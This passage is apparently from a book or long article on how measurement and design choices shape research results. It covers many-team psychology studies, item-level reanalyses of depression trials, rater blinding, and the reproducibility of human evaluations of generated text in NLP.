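| Answers | 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much") | 1 (more negative) to 7 (more positive) |
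| Score | Average of the four answers | How much more positively they rate the majority groups than the minority groups |
| Score that counts as no effect | 3 ("moderately") | 0 (no gap) |

Both approaches are reasonable. Team 2 asks directly about prejudiced associations, which are the subject of the research question. Team 3 lets participants answer without calling themselves prejudiced, and its comparison with majority groups adjusts for people who rate everyone high or low.

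A participant might admit to a slight bias. On Team 2's questionnaire, she answers "slightly" four times and scores 2, which counts against the hypothesis because it is below 3. On Team 3's, she rates the majority groups 5 and the minority groups 4, and this gap of 1 counts in favour. If most participants were like her, the two studies would find significant effects in opposite directions, even though everyone had admitted to the same bias.

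Each study compares one set of answers with a fixed number, so the result depends directly on which number is chosen. Neither has a second condition that could cancel out a bias in the questionnaire, so the wording of the questions also affects the result. In the original study, about three-quarters of students agreed with statements such as one that they "sometimes have prejudiced feelings", which began with the qualification that they did not necessarily agree with those feelings. Landy and colleagues suspect that such qualifications made the statements easier to agree with.

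### What the 64 designs found

Because the teams used different scales, Landy and colleagues converted most results to Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

A *d* of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart. For questionnaires with only one condition, the no-effect score replaces the second average. Positive values agree with the original hypothesis and negative values contradict it.

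Different designs produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions for four of the five hypotheses in the first sample and three of the five in the second. The narrowest range of effect sizes for any hypothesis in either sample was *d* = −0.37 to +0.26, for a question about whether people object more to doping in sport when the drug breaks the league's rules or when it breaks the law.

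The following table shows the average effects across designs, with 95% confidence intervals for the two samples combined. The last row gives correlations instead of *d*. In that row, "duty-based" judgments rest on rules and obligations rather than consequences.

| Hypothesis | First sample | Second sample | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People report automatic prejudice | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.19) |
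| Extreme first offers reduce trust | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.82 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| People morally praise those who work without needing the money | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.39) |
| A league's ban on a drug matters more than a legal ban | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| People who make duty-based moral judgments are happier | .06 | .03 | .04 (.01 to .08) |

The pooled results supported the hypotheses about extreme offers and needless work. The combined correlation with happiness was tiny and barely statistically significant, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, found strong evidence against a correlation. The researchers who had proposed this hypothesis accepted that the project did not support it.

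Yet all five original findings held up when Landy and colleagues combined both samples and looked only at the original materials. The usual kind of replication gives the original questionnaire to new participants, so it keeps whatever is peculiar to that questionnaire. Such replications would have produced five successes, even though three of the five hypotheses failed when other people designed the tests.

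The differences between designs were also stable. Across the 64 designs, effects in the first sample correlated at .92 with effects in the second, so a design that gave an unusually high or low result tended to do so again. Effects were smaller overall in the second sample, significantly so for 21 designs, and Landy and colleagues could not explain why.

### Why one design gives too narrow a confidence interval

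A confidence interval normally describes how results would vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants, but not how they would vary with new materials. Psychologists have long known this, and in 2012 Judd, Westfall and Kenny proposed treating an experiment's stimuli as a random factor, as researchers already treat participants as a sample from a larger population.

Landy and colleagues apply this idea to whole designs. They treat the 12 or 13 designs for a hypothesis as a sample from all the designs that researchers might reasonably have written, and they model the effect $y_i$ found with design $i$ as

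$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average true effect over all such designs. The term $u_i$ is how far the true effect in this design lies from that average, and its variance is $\tau^2$. The term $e_i$ is the sampling error that arises because only some people took part, and its variance is $v_i$. Adding participants reduces $v_i$ but does not change $\tau^2$.

The hypothesis about needless work, which pooling supported, shows how much this matters. In the first sample $\mu$ was 0.33 and $\tau^2$ was 0.09. Suppose a team had run just one design, with 300 people in each of two conditions, and happened to find exactly 0.33. The sampling variance of *d* is then about 2/300, or 0.0067, and the usual 95% interval is

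$$0.33 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.0067} = 0.17 \text{ to } 0.49$$

The team would report clear support. But if the claim is about moral praise for needless work in general, the interval also has to allow for the choice of design:

$$0.33 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.0067 + 0.09} = -0.28 \text{ to } 0.94$$

This interval is almost four times as wide and includes zero. Recruiting more people would hardly narrow it, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin from 0.61 to 0.59. Averaging the results of 13 designs of the same size reduces the margin to about 0.17, close to what Landy and colleagues report. If the true effects are normally distributed, as assumed in the model, roughly one reasonable design in seven would still have a true effect below zero, even though the hypothesis holds on average.

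The square root of $\tau^2$ is the standard deviation of the true effects between designs. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* reports values from 0.14 to 0.78, in units of *d*, across the ten analyses by Landy and colleagues and one from a later project. It also reports *H*, the total standard deviation of the effects divided by the part due to sampling error. *H* ranges from 1.92 to 10.44, with a median of 3.36, so a typical interval from a single design would need to be more than three times as wide to account for variation between designs. Effects varied substantially more between designs than between the populations sampled.

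These calculations depend on how well the designs represent the reasonable alternatives, and nobody has a list of those to sample from at random. Landy and colleagues recruited teams through their own professional networks and allowed only short online questionnaires, which probably made the designs more alike than usual. A later project, *Competition and moral behavior*, came closer to random sampling by drawing 45 designs at random from 95 that research teams had submitted. It divided 18,123 participants among them and found that competition made people behave slightly less morally on average. The standard deviation between designs was about 1.6 times the average standard error. That ratio is lower than in most of the analyses by Landy and colleagues, but it is still enough to nearly double the width of a single design's interval.

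Some of the spread may also come from converting the results to *d*. Landy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare raw results, because each team had its own outcome measure. Random measurement error shrinks standardized effects, and some questionnaires are probably noisier than others. But this error only pulls effects towards zero, so it cannot explain significant effects in opposite directions.

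### Could other scientists see it coming?

If experts could tell from the materials which designs would give high or low results, readers could correct for the choice of design. Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to read the materials and predict the outcomes. The average prediction for each design correlated at .71 with the effect found in the first sample. Much of this accuracy came from knowing which hypotheses were likely to hold, but the scientists also did better than chance at predicting how results would differ between designs for the same hypothesis.

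This second ability was weak. Within a hypothesis, when an individual forecaster predicted an effect 0.10 higher for one design than for another, the observed effect was only about 0.01 higher on average. Noise in individual guesses makes this figure understate the forecasters' judgment. Their average predictions for the 64 designs also varied far too little, with a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.56 for the observed effects. Averaging many people's guesses reduces their spread, but someone relying on these averages would still not have expected the effects to differ as much as they did. Offering half of the forecasters up to $60 for accuracy made no difference.

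### Were some of the designs simply bad?

Poorly written questionnaires do not seem to fully explain these results. The forecasters had also rated how informative each design was as a test of its hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 10. Designs with higher ratings gave somewhat more support to the original hypotheses, with a correlation of .31. But when Landy and colleagues dropped the 18 designs rated below 5, the results for all five hypotheses stayed much the same. No teams were especially good at finding effects, either. The hypothesis helped to predict the size of the effect, but knowing which team had written the materials did not.

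That is good evidence that a few careless teams were not to blame. It is weaker evidence that the remaining designs measured the same construct, because the ratings are opinions from the same people who were predicting the results. Campbell and Fiske would have asked whether people who score high on one team's measure also score high on another's. The project's data cannot be used to check this, because each participant saw only one design per hypothesis.

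Some designs seem to test a different hypothesis. For the question about automatic prejudice, Team 4 asked participants to describe someone with a "morally tainted job", such as a debt collector or an exotic dancer, and then to say whether they intuitively thought badly of that person. Someone who disapproves of debt collection could score high without holding any stereotype about a social group. A critic could fairly exclude this design, but would have to explain why debt collectors don't count among "negatively stereotyped social groups", which the original hypothesis did not settle. Landy and colleagues suggest that spelling out a theory more fully beforehand would leave less room for such differences. They also warn against generalizing from five hypotheses to the rest of psychology.

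All the materials, data and analysis scripts are public, so critics can test their objections, for instance by leaving out Team 4's design or rescoring Team 2's answers with a different no-effect value.

### One dataset, many measures

Landy and colleagues varied the whole study, including what participants read. Schweinsberg, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Same data, different conclusions*, instead gave every analyst the same records and let them decide how to measure the constructs. The records contained 7,975 comments by 728 people, 128 of them women, from Edge, an invitation-only online forum where scientists and other intellectuals debate. The analysts tested whether a woman participates more actively when more women are in the discussion, and whether higher-status people are more verbose.

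Neither status nor verbosity has an obvious measure, and no two analysts made all the same choices. For status, analysts used academic job rank, citation counts, the ranking of a person's university, or combinations of these. For verbosity, some counted words or characters per comment, and one counted how many conversations a person joined in a year. Someone who joins many conversations but writes short comments is verbose by the yearly count and terse by the other measures.

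| Number of analyses | Significant, as predicted | Not significant, as predicted | Not significant, opposite | Significant, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women are more active among women | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Higher status, more verbose | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

One further analysis of status gave a result without a direction.

Some of the majority's agreement in the first row may come from a flaw in the measures. Three analysts measured women's participation by adding up the comments of all the women in a conversation, and all three found a positive effect. Every woman who joins a conversation adds at least one comment, so this total rises with the number of women even if no woman becomes more talkative. One of these analyses had by far the strongest statistical result of the 14. Five analysts counted comments per woman, a measure closer to the hypothesis, and three of them got negative estimates.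 These groups of analysts are small and also differed in other ways, but a majority vote would have given the flawed measure as much weight as the better ones.

Schweinsberg and colleagues used a multiverse analysis, in which a computer runs every sensible combination of the analysts' choices, to find out why the analysts' results disagreed. The choice of how to measure the constructs affected the results more than statistical choices, such as which other variables to control for. But the results depended on many decisions at once, and no single choice or pair of choices explained much of the variation. A reader could not have predicted an analyst's result just from knowing how the analyst had measured status.

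In an earlier project of the same kind, the coordinators gave 29 teams data on football referees and fixed the main variables, skin tone and red cards, in advance. About 69% of the teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, and none found one in the opposite direction. The contrast with the study by Schweinsberg and colleagues suggests that significant reversals become more likely when analysts also choose the measures, although the data and hypotheses differed too. Schweinsberg and colleagues had also picked their two hypotheses from eleven partly because analysts in a pilot had disagreed about them, so the amount of disagreement is probably not typical. In the Swiss research magazine Horizons, Leonhard Held of the University of Zurich pointed out that the analysts had no say in the choice of forum, and he doubted that one forum could support general claims about group behaviour.

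The project also showed how hard it is for outsiders to check an analysis. Of the 49 people who submitted work, only 23 supplied code that others could run and enough detail, even though they knew the project was about analytic choices. Reviewers then excluded eight more analyses because of errors. To record what a finished script leaves out, Schweinsberg and colleagues built a platform that logged every command and prompted the analysts to explain the options they had rejected.

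More recent work finds fewer outright reversals. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) reported on independent reanalyses of published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 *d* of the original result, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% found the opposite effect. The rest found no effect or were inconclusive. Reanalysis uses existing data, so it misses the variation that comes from writing different materials. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which used about 5,000 runs by AI analysts, has the same limitation and also specified in advance what the analysts should estimate.

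Another way to study variation between designs is to keep the outcome measure fixed. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) does this with a game in which players decide how much to pay into a common fund and, in some versions, can punish one another. The researchers ran many versions themselves instead of collecting designs from independent teams. They scored every version on the same efficiency scale, so they could compare the effects of punishment directly, without converting them to standard deviations as Landy and colleagues had to.

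## Depression trials: which score is analysed and who does the rating

For about half a century, most antidepressant trials have judged the drugs by the total score on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Sharing a measure lets researchers compare results directly, but any fault in the measure affects every trial that uses it. Even when trials use the same scale, their results can change if researchers analyse only part of it, or if the rater knows which treatment each patient received.

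### What the Hamilton scale adds up

The psychiatrist Max Hamilton published his depression rating scale in 1960. A clinician interviews the patient and then grades a list of symptoms, 17 in the most common version, using a short description of each grade. On the depressed mood item, for example, a 1 means the patient mentions sadness only when asked, and a 3 means it shows in the patient's face, posture or voice. Nine items run from 0 to 4 and eight from 0 to 2, so the total can range from 0 to 52. The usual outcome in a trial is how far this total falls during treatment.

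The scale covers more than mood because depression is a syndrome, a group of symptoms that tend to occur together. Many depressed people sleep badly, lose weight or lose interest in sex. But adding up the grades also gives each symptom a weight, because a point for waking at night counts as much as a point for suicidal thoughts. The three sleep items can contribute up to 6 points to the total, while depressed mood can contribute only 4.

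Some items also describe common side effects of antidepressants. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a widely used class of these drugs, can upset digestion, disturb sleep and reduce sexual interest. Suppose a patient's mood improves from 3 to 1, but the drug raises her score for digestive symptoms from 0 to 1 and for sexual symptoms from 0 to 2. Her total rises by one point, so she scores as slightly more depressed. Hieronymus, Lisinski and colleagues (2021), in *Do side effects of antidepressants impact efficacy estimates*, point out that raters could also make the opposite mistake, recording a symptom of depression as a side effect.

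A drug's side effects can also improve the total. Tricyclics, an older class of antidepressants, make people sleepy, which could lower scores on the sleep items even if mood stayed the same. In both cases the error is condition-dependent, because it mainly affects patients who take the drug.

### The same trials, scored by one item

About half of the manufacturers' placebo-controlled trials of SSRIs had failed to show a significant advantage for the drug. In *Consistent superiority of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors over placebo*, Hieronymus, Emilsson and colleagues (2015) examined whether using the total score partly explained this. They obtained each patient's item scores from three manufacturers and reanalysed 18 trials with 6,669 adults. Because some trials had tested several drugs or doses, there were 32 comparisons with placebo. The team analysed each comparison once with the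 total score and once with only the depressed mood item, usually using the ratings from week 6.

| 32 comparisons with placebo | Total of 17 items | Depressed mood only |
|---|---|---|
| Drug significantly better | 14 | 29 |
| No significant difference | 18 | 3 |
| Average effect, in standard deviations | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Fifteen comparisons changed from failure to success, and none changed the other way.

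One trial of paroxetine shows how this can happen. The patients on the standard tablet and those on placebo both began with an average total of 23.4 and ended with 14.1, so the total showed no benefit at all. Average depressed mood began at 2.9 in both groups but fell to 1.6 with paroxetine and 1.9 with placebo, a significant difference. The other 16 items must therefore have ended slightly worse with paroxetine, at 12.5 points against 12.2. (These figures leave out one clinic with 18 patients, which Hieronymus and colleagues excluded because its results favoured paroxetine far more than those of the other clinics.)

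The counts of successes and failures make the two outcomes look more different than they are. When Hieronymus and colleagues pooled all the patients, the effect was 0.27 standard deviations on the total score and 0.40 on depressed mood. A trial with 100 patients in each group, about the size of many of these, has roughly a 48% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 and an 81% chance of detecting one of 0.40, so a moderate change in effect size can turn many failures into successes. A trial that uses the total score needs about 2.2 times as many patients as one that uses depressed mood for the same chance of success.

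### Why adding items can hide an effect

Suppose a researcher adds two items with the same standard deviation. If the drug's effects on them are $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the correlation between the items is $r$, the effect on their sum is

$$d_{\text{sum}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2r}}$$

If two items are uncorrelated and the drug improves the first by 0.40 but has no effect on the second, the effect on their sum is only 0.28, because the second item adds variation between patients but no benefit. If the drug improves both items by 0.40, the effect on the sum is 0.57. Adding items can therefore make a measure more or less sensitive, depending on how the items respond to treatment and how strongly they are correlated.

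The pooled results show that many Hamilton items hardly responded to SSRIs.

| Item | Maximum points | Effect of SSRIs compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 4 | 0.40 |
| Psychological anxiety | 4 | 0.30 |
| Guilt | 4 | 0.26 |
| Work and activities | 4 | 0.23 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 4 | 0.22 |
| Slowed thought and movement | 4 | 0.21 |
| General bodily symptoms | 2 | 0.16 |
| Insomnia (three items) | 2 each | 0.07 to 0.13 |
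| Hypochondria | 4 | 0.12 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.08 |
| Lack of insight into the illness | 2 | 0.07 |
| Physical signs of anxiety | 4 | 0.06 |
| Sexual symptoms | 2 | −0.01 |
| Digestive symptoms | 2 | −0.02 |
| Weight loss | 2 | −0.06 |

Half of the 52 points belong to items with an effect of 0.13 or less. The last three items, which overlap with side effects, have slightly negative effects, although only the one for weight loss is statistically significant. Patients on SSRIs were more likely than patients on placebo to get worse on each of the three. But these items account for only 6 points, so side effects are probably a smaller part of the problem than the many items that barely changed. Some items had little room to improve. Weight loss, for example, averaged only 0.3 out of 2 at the start.

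### Mood, the total or a short scale

Hieronymus and colleagues argue that a drug which reliably improves depressed mood can hardly be called ineffective, though they don't claim that depressed mood alone is the best way to measure depression. Depressed mood is one of two core symptoms in the DSM, the standard American diagnostic manual, and a diagnosis requires at least one of the two. The US drug regulator has long given the item particular weight, and almost all the patients had the symptom when the trials began.

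The total score also has advantages. Someone whose mood improves but who still can't sleep or work has not fully recovered, and the depressed-mood item alone would miss this. In an older study that Hieronymus and colleagues cite, two clinicians rating the same patients also agreed more closely on the total (reliability of .82 at the end of treatment) than on depressed mood (.72). Side effects matter to patients too, but a trial can report them separately. If the depression score includes them, readers cannot distinguish a drug that does nothing from one that relieves depression but causes nausea.

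As a compromise, several psychiatrists have proposed shorter scales made up of the items most closely related to depression. The best known, by Per Bech and colleagues, combines depressed mood, guilt, work and activities, slowness, psychological anxiety and general bodily symptoms. In the pooled data, the effect on this scale was 0.35, closer to the result for mood than to that for the total. The scale covers more of the syndrome than a single item does, and Bech and colleagues proposed it decades before this reanalysis.

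That timing matters because a researcher who chooses an outcome after seeing the data can choose whichever one gives the desired answer. If a drug had no effect and the 17 items were independent, a trial would have a 58% chance of a significant result on at least one of them. The items are correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but still far above the usual 5%.

Hieronymus and colleagues planned their reanalysis after the trials had ended. Earlier studies had already found that depressed mood was among the items that responded most to antidepressants, so they had reason to expect a favourable result. But they used the same item in every comparison rather than picking the best one for each trial. With this many patients, the standard error of the pooled effects is only about 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain why depressed mood showed a larger effect than the other items. One of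 the four authors had advised or received fees from two companies that make SSRIs.

Hieronymus and colleagues' results show that the total score is less sensitive to treatment in these trials than the most responsive item, but sensitivity alone does not establish which is the more valid measure. A measure can respond strongly to a treatment for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, patients who realise from side effects that they are taking the real drug may feel more hopeful and describe their mood more favourably. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for this.

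The ranking of the items also depends on the drug and the patients. In an earlier analysis of tricyclics, guilt and suicidal thoughts responded as strongly as depressed mood. Most of the SSRI trials excluded suicidal patients, which left less room for improvement in suicidal thoughts. *Item-based analysis of the effects of duloxetine in depression* (Lisinski, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, applies this approach to another type of antidepressant. *Influence of baseline severity on the effects of SSRIs in depression*, also from the group, covers 8,262 patients in 28 trials. It compares the total, the mood item, a six-item scale and the 11 items left out of that scale, so readers can see what those 11 items contribute to the total.

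### Seven scales and 52 symptoms

Researchers can also choose a different scale. They usually pick one and then draw conclusions about depression in general, so *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (Fried, 2017) compared the content of seven common depression scales, which together cover 52 different symptoms. According to Mad in America's report on the results, *Are Different Depression Scales Measuring the Same Thing?*, 40% of the symptoms (about 21) appear in only one scale and 12% (about 6) appear in all seven.

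Montgomery and Åsberg designed their depression scale in 1979 to be more sensitive to change. Two of its ten equally weighted items are about sadness, so sadness makes up a fifth of the maximum score, while depressed mood makes up only a thirteenth of the Hamilton scale's maximum. The Montgomery–Åsberg scale has no item for sexual symptoms.

Fried compared the scales' questions, so the comparison does not show how often the scales would lead to different results. Scores on the Hamilton and Montgomery–Åsberg scales are highly correlated but, as with the test suites, a high correlation does not guarantee the same estimate of an effect. Scales that weight sleep differently could give different estimates whenever one treatment is more sedating than the other.

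The scale can also affect who takes part, because researchers often require a minimum score. In Medical Xpress' *The heterogeneous nature of depression* (2016), Fried argues that the Hamilton scale, which focuses on physical symptoms, would select different people than the Beck scale, which focuses on thoughts and feelings. Two trials might then disagree because they studied different patients, and rescoring the answers could not correct for that.

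Patients with the same total on the same scale may have very different symptoms. One patient who scores 20 may be suicidal, while another may be mainly anxious and sleepless. The British Psychological Society's *Depression* reports that Fried and a colleague found 1,030 different combinations of symptoms among 3,703 depressed patients.

One response is a core outcome set, a list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure as a minimum. Researchers, patients and clinicians normally agree on the list in advance, so a team cannot quietly drop an outcome with a disappointing result. *A comprehensive mapping of outcomes following psychotherapy for adolescent depression* supports this approach. Asked what had changed after therapy, young people, parents and therapists mentioned symptoms most often, but they also talked about daily functioning and family relationships. A core set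 makes trials easier to compare, although it must still specify an instrument and a scoring rule for each outcome. If it listed only "depressive symptoms", researchers could still choose any of Fried's seven scales.

### When the rater knows the treatment

Each Hamilton grade depends on a clinician's judgment, and knowing who received the treatment may influence that judgment. Drug trials usually hide this from the clinician by giving the control group a placebo. In psychotherapy trials the patients know which treatment they had, but a blinded rater, an independent person who does not know, can conduct the interview.

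The most direct way to find out whether blinding matters is to have a blinded and an unblinded rater assess the same patients. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) found 16 trials that did this and had usable results, with a total of 2,854 patients. On average, the treatment effect was 0.34 standard deviations with blinded raters and 0.23 standard deviations larger with unblinded raters (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). Unblinded raters therefore exaggerated the effect by 68%, although the interval runs from 14% to 230%. A bias of 0.23 would be nearly as large as the effect of SSRIs on the Hamilton total.

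Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, had already compared blinded and unblinded raters on outcomes with only two values, such as whether a wound has healed. They used odds ratios, which divide the odds of a bad outcome under the new treatment by the odds in the control group, so a lower number means a more effective treatment. In 21 trials, unblinded raters produced odds ratios that were 36% lower on average. An odds ratio of 0.50 from blinded raters would become 0.32 from unblinded raters.

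| Treatment failures counted | New treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| By blinded raters | 649 | 686 |
| By unblinded raters | 421 | 563 |
| Reduction | 35% | 18% |

Unblinded raters were more lenient towards both groups, but about twice as lenient towards patients who had received the new treatment. The raters therefore introduced condition-dependent error.

The two kinds of rater agreed on 78% of assessments in the typical trial, and changing the assessments of about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. High agreement between raters therefore does not rule out bias. The trial with the largest bias in the 2013 review compared two injections for facial wrinkles, and its raters used a scale with a reported reliability of .87. By contrast, the two people who scored the F-Secure programs disagreed widely about individual programs but hardly at all about the effect.

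These reviews provide less evidence about depression than their averages suggest. Only two of the 16 trials in the 2013 review were psychiatric, one on panic disorder and one on suicide risk, and neither showed a clear bias. One of the three wrinkle trials and both trials of a laser treatment for angina had much larger differences than most of the others. In some trials the raters also followed different procedures. For example, the blinded rater looked at photographs while the unblinded rater examined the patient. In the six trials where both followed the same procedure, the exaggeration was only 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. The subgroups are too small to show whether the difference in procedure explains the result, but that possibility is a reason not to apply the 68% directly to Hamilton ratings.

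Across 43 trials with internal comparisons of this kind, found in searches up to 2024, the exaggeration in odds ratios was smaller, at 29% (interval 8% to 45%). This estimate combines scale and binary outcomes.

### Why a larger study found no average effect

In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) used published meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials of the same treatment. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the trials that had used blinding with those that had not, and then averaged the differences. The study covered 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials. For the blinding of raters who assessed subjective outcomes, they had 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials and found no average difference. They also found no clear trend towards more bias with more subjective outcomes, among which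 they include the Hamilton score.

The following table compares these results with those of the earlier reviews. A positive number in the first row, or a ratio below 1 in the second, means that unblinded ratings made the treatment look better. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| | Two raters, same patients (Hróbjartsson and colleagues) | Blinded and unblinded trials (Moustgaard and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
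| Rating scales, difference in standard deviations | 0.23 (0.06 to 0.40) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.22) |
| Two-valued outcomes, ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 1.01 (0.85 to 1.20) |

The ranges overlap, and an exaggeration of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations on rating scales would fit both results. Moustgaard and colleagues included far more trials, but their estimates are still imprecise because separate trials differ in many ways.

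Those differences can also hide a bias. Suppose unblinded raters exaggerate the effect by 0.2 standard deviations, but unblinded trials also admit a broader range of patients, for whom the effect is 0.2 standard deviations smaller. The two kinds of trial would then show the same effect. Moustgaard and colleagues consider this possible, although they expected such differences to make the bias look larger, because unblinded trials tend to have other weaknesses that make treatments look better. Misclassifying trials as blinded or unblinded would also bring the estimated bias closer to zero. Meta-analysts may also be more willing to combine the two kinds of trial when their results are similar.

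Comparing two raters within a trial avoids most of these problems, because the patients and their treatment are the same, so it gives better evidence that knowing the treatment can change a rating. But few trials use two sets of raters, and those that do may be unusual, so the size of the bias may not be the same in other trials. Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones covers a wider range of medicine and comes closer to measuring how much they differ in practice, but it cannot isolate the cause. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their result and still recommend blinding. The case for blinding is strong in depression trials, because an independent rater costs little compared with the rest of a trial and the effects that researchers are looking for are small.

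Blinding the rater does not remove all bias from depression trials, because a Hamilton rating depends heavily on what the patient says. Patients who know they received the treatment they hoped for may report fewer symptoms, and a blinded clinician will record those answers. Moustgaard and colleagues found no clear average effect of blinding patients either, but they cite a review of 12 trials that each randomly assigned patients to blinded and unblinded parts. In the trials of complementary medicine with patient-reported outcomes, lack of blinding exaggerated the treatment effect by 0.56 standard deviations.

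### What later researchers need to rescore a trial

The reanalysis of the SSRI trials was possible only because the manufacturers had kept each patient's score on every item. Eli Lilly, which makes fluoxetine, could not provide its trial data because they were not in electronic form.

Researchers need recordings of the interviews to check the raters, because even item scores include one clinician's judgment. In two trials in the 2013 review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, one on Parkinson's disease and one on cerebral palsy, blinded raters scored videos of patients whom unblinded raters had examined in person. Depression researchers could do the same with recorded interviews, if patients consent and someone first removes any remarks that reveal the treatment. A new rater would still hear only the answers to the first clinician's questions, so the trial's records should also include the interview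 guide and state what that clinician knew about the patient's treatment.

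## Human ratings of generated text: attempts to repeat published evaluations

Researchers who evaluate machine-written text have no common instrument like the Hamilton scale, which gives clinicians a shared list of symptoms and a description of each grade. They ask people to rate the output of several systems, and usually write their own questions and instructions. In recent years, laboratories in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, have repeated some of these evaluations by showing the same texts to new raters.

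### From a text to an average rating

A team comparing two programs that summarise news articles has to choose a criterion, such as fluency (how well the summary reads), accuracy (whether it agrees with the article) or overall quality, and then word a question for raters. If the question is only "How fluent is this summary?", raters must decide what fluency means. If it is "How grammatical and readable is this text?", a rater who finds a summary grammatical but hard to read must decide which quality matters more.

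The team also chooses how raters answer. Raters might score each summary separately, for example from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two shown side by side. A side-by-side choice is easier to make, but it cannot show that both summaries are bad. The raters may be students, colleagues, specialists or people hired online, with or without training. The team then combines their answers, perhaps by averaging them or taking a majority vote.

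For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer generated texts. Raters gave yes-or-no judgments in 26% of the papers, and side-by-side comparisons, agreement scales and numerical scales each appeared in a little over 20%. Among the papers that reported these numbers, the typical one had three raters and 170 rated items. Only about half of the papers included the guidelines for raters, so readers of the rest could not know how the raters understood the task.

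### One name, fifteen meanings

The name of a criterion is a poor guide to what researchers measured. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at the main conferences on text generation. The papers reported 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 names. Howcroft and colleagues used the definitions, questions and other details in each paper to work out what the raters had judged, and reduced the 204 names to 71 distinct criteria.

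"Fluency" covered 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing. "Readability" covered ten. Some papers measured readability and called it fluency, while others did the reverse. Two papers could therefore report contradictory results about fluency without actually disagreeing, or report the same result under different names.

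The figures of 71 and 15 are rough because the reviewers found it hard to agree. In a test on ten other papers, the five reviewers who agreed most with the rest scored only 0.25 on an agreement statistic where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The reviewers revised their guidelines afterwards, but much of the difficulty came from the papers, which did not define the criterion for 279 of the 478 evaluations and did not give the question put to raters for 311.

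### ReproHum: 177 papers and six experiments

The ReproHum project aimed to find which features of a human evaluation make it repeatable, such as the number of raters or the difficulty of their task. The researchers planned to have pairs of laboratories repeat a balanced set of published experiments. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe why they had to abandon this plan in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*.

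They began with papers published between 2018 and 2022 in two leading outlets, the ACL conference and the journal TACL, that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They dropped papers that discussed human evaluation without doing any, and papers whose evaluations followed raters over a long period, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments to repeat.

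| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Papers found by the search | 177 |
| Papers suitable for repetition | 116 |
| Papers whose authors replied | 45 |
| Papers whose authors supplied enough to continue | 20 (28 experiments) |
| Papers with every required detail | 15 (20 experiments) |
| Experiments chosen for repetition | 6 |
| Chosen experiments without a known flaw | 1 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for anyone to repeat the evaluation. The number of raters was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of rater was unclear in 37. The team therefore asked each paper's authors for the texts that raters had seen, the form or screen they had used, the number and type of raters, and the total cost. Authors replied for 39% of the papers, but many could not help, most often because they had left the university, usually after finishing a graduate degree, and had not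 kept the files. Some who worked for companies could not share their files for business reasons.

Belz and colleagues put the share of usable papers at 13%, or 15 of 116. That excludes the 61 papers dropped at the start, some because they would have been too expensive to repeat. Authors who never replied may still have had complete records, so the 13% measures the records a determined outsider could obtain rather than those that existed.

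The flaws came to light only when the team prepared to run the six experiments and compared the papers with the authors' files. They included:

- published averages that made systems look better or worse than the ratings showed
- texts that appeared in a fixed order although the authors had meant to shuffle them
- a number of rated texts in the paper that did not match the files
- raters who had done very unequal amounts of work, in an experiment that reported equal amounts
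- attention checks for only some raters, with the earlier answers of those who failed left in the data
- a method of combining answers that favoured one preferred rater over an average

Reading the papers would not have revealed most of these mistakes. A faithful repetition would copy them, but a corrected one would differ from the original in more than its raters. Belz and colleagues therefore decided to standardise and correct each experiment, then have two laboratories run it so that they could compare the two new studies.

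### A measure of closeness

ReproNLP collected the results of these repetitions. It is a series of shared exercises in which laboratories repeat evaluations and report their findings in a common form. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) cover what they expect to be the last round. Eight new studies, all by ReproHum's partner laboratories, repeated six experiments. Each study covered one criterion and one set of texts.

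The exercise relies mainly on a coefficient of variation, written CV*, which expresses the spread of the original and repeat scores as a percentage of their average. Lower values mean closer results. *RecourseBench* (2026), which uses the same measure for another kind of machine-learning experiment, gives the formula, here multiplied by 100 to make it a percentage:

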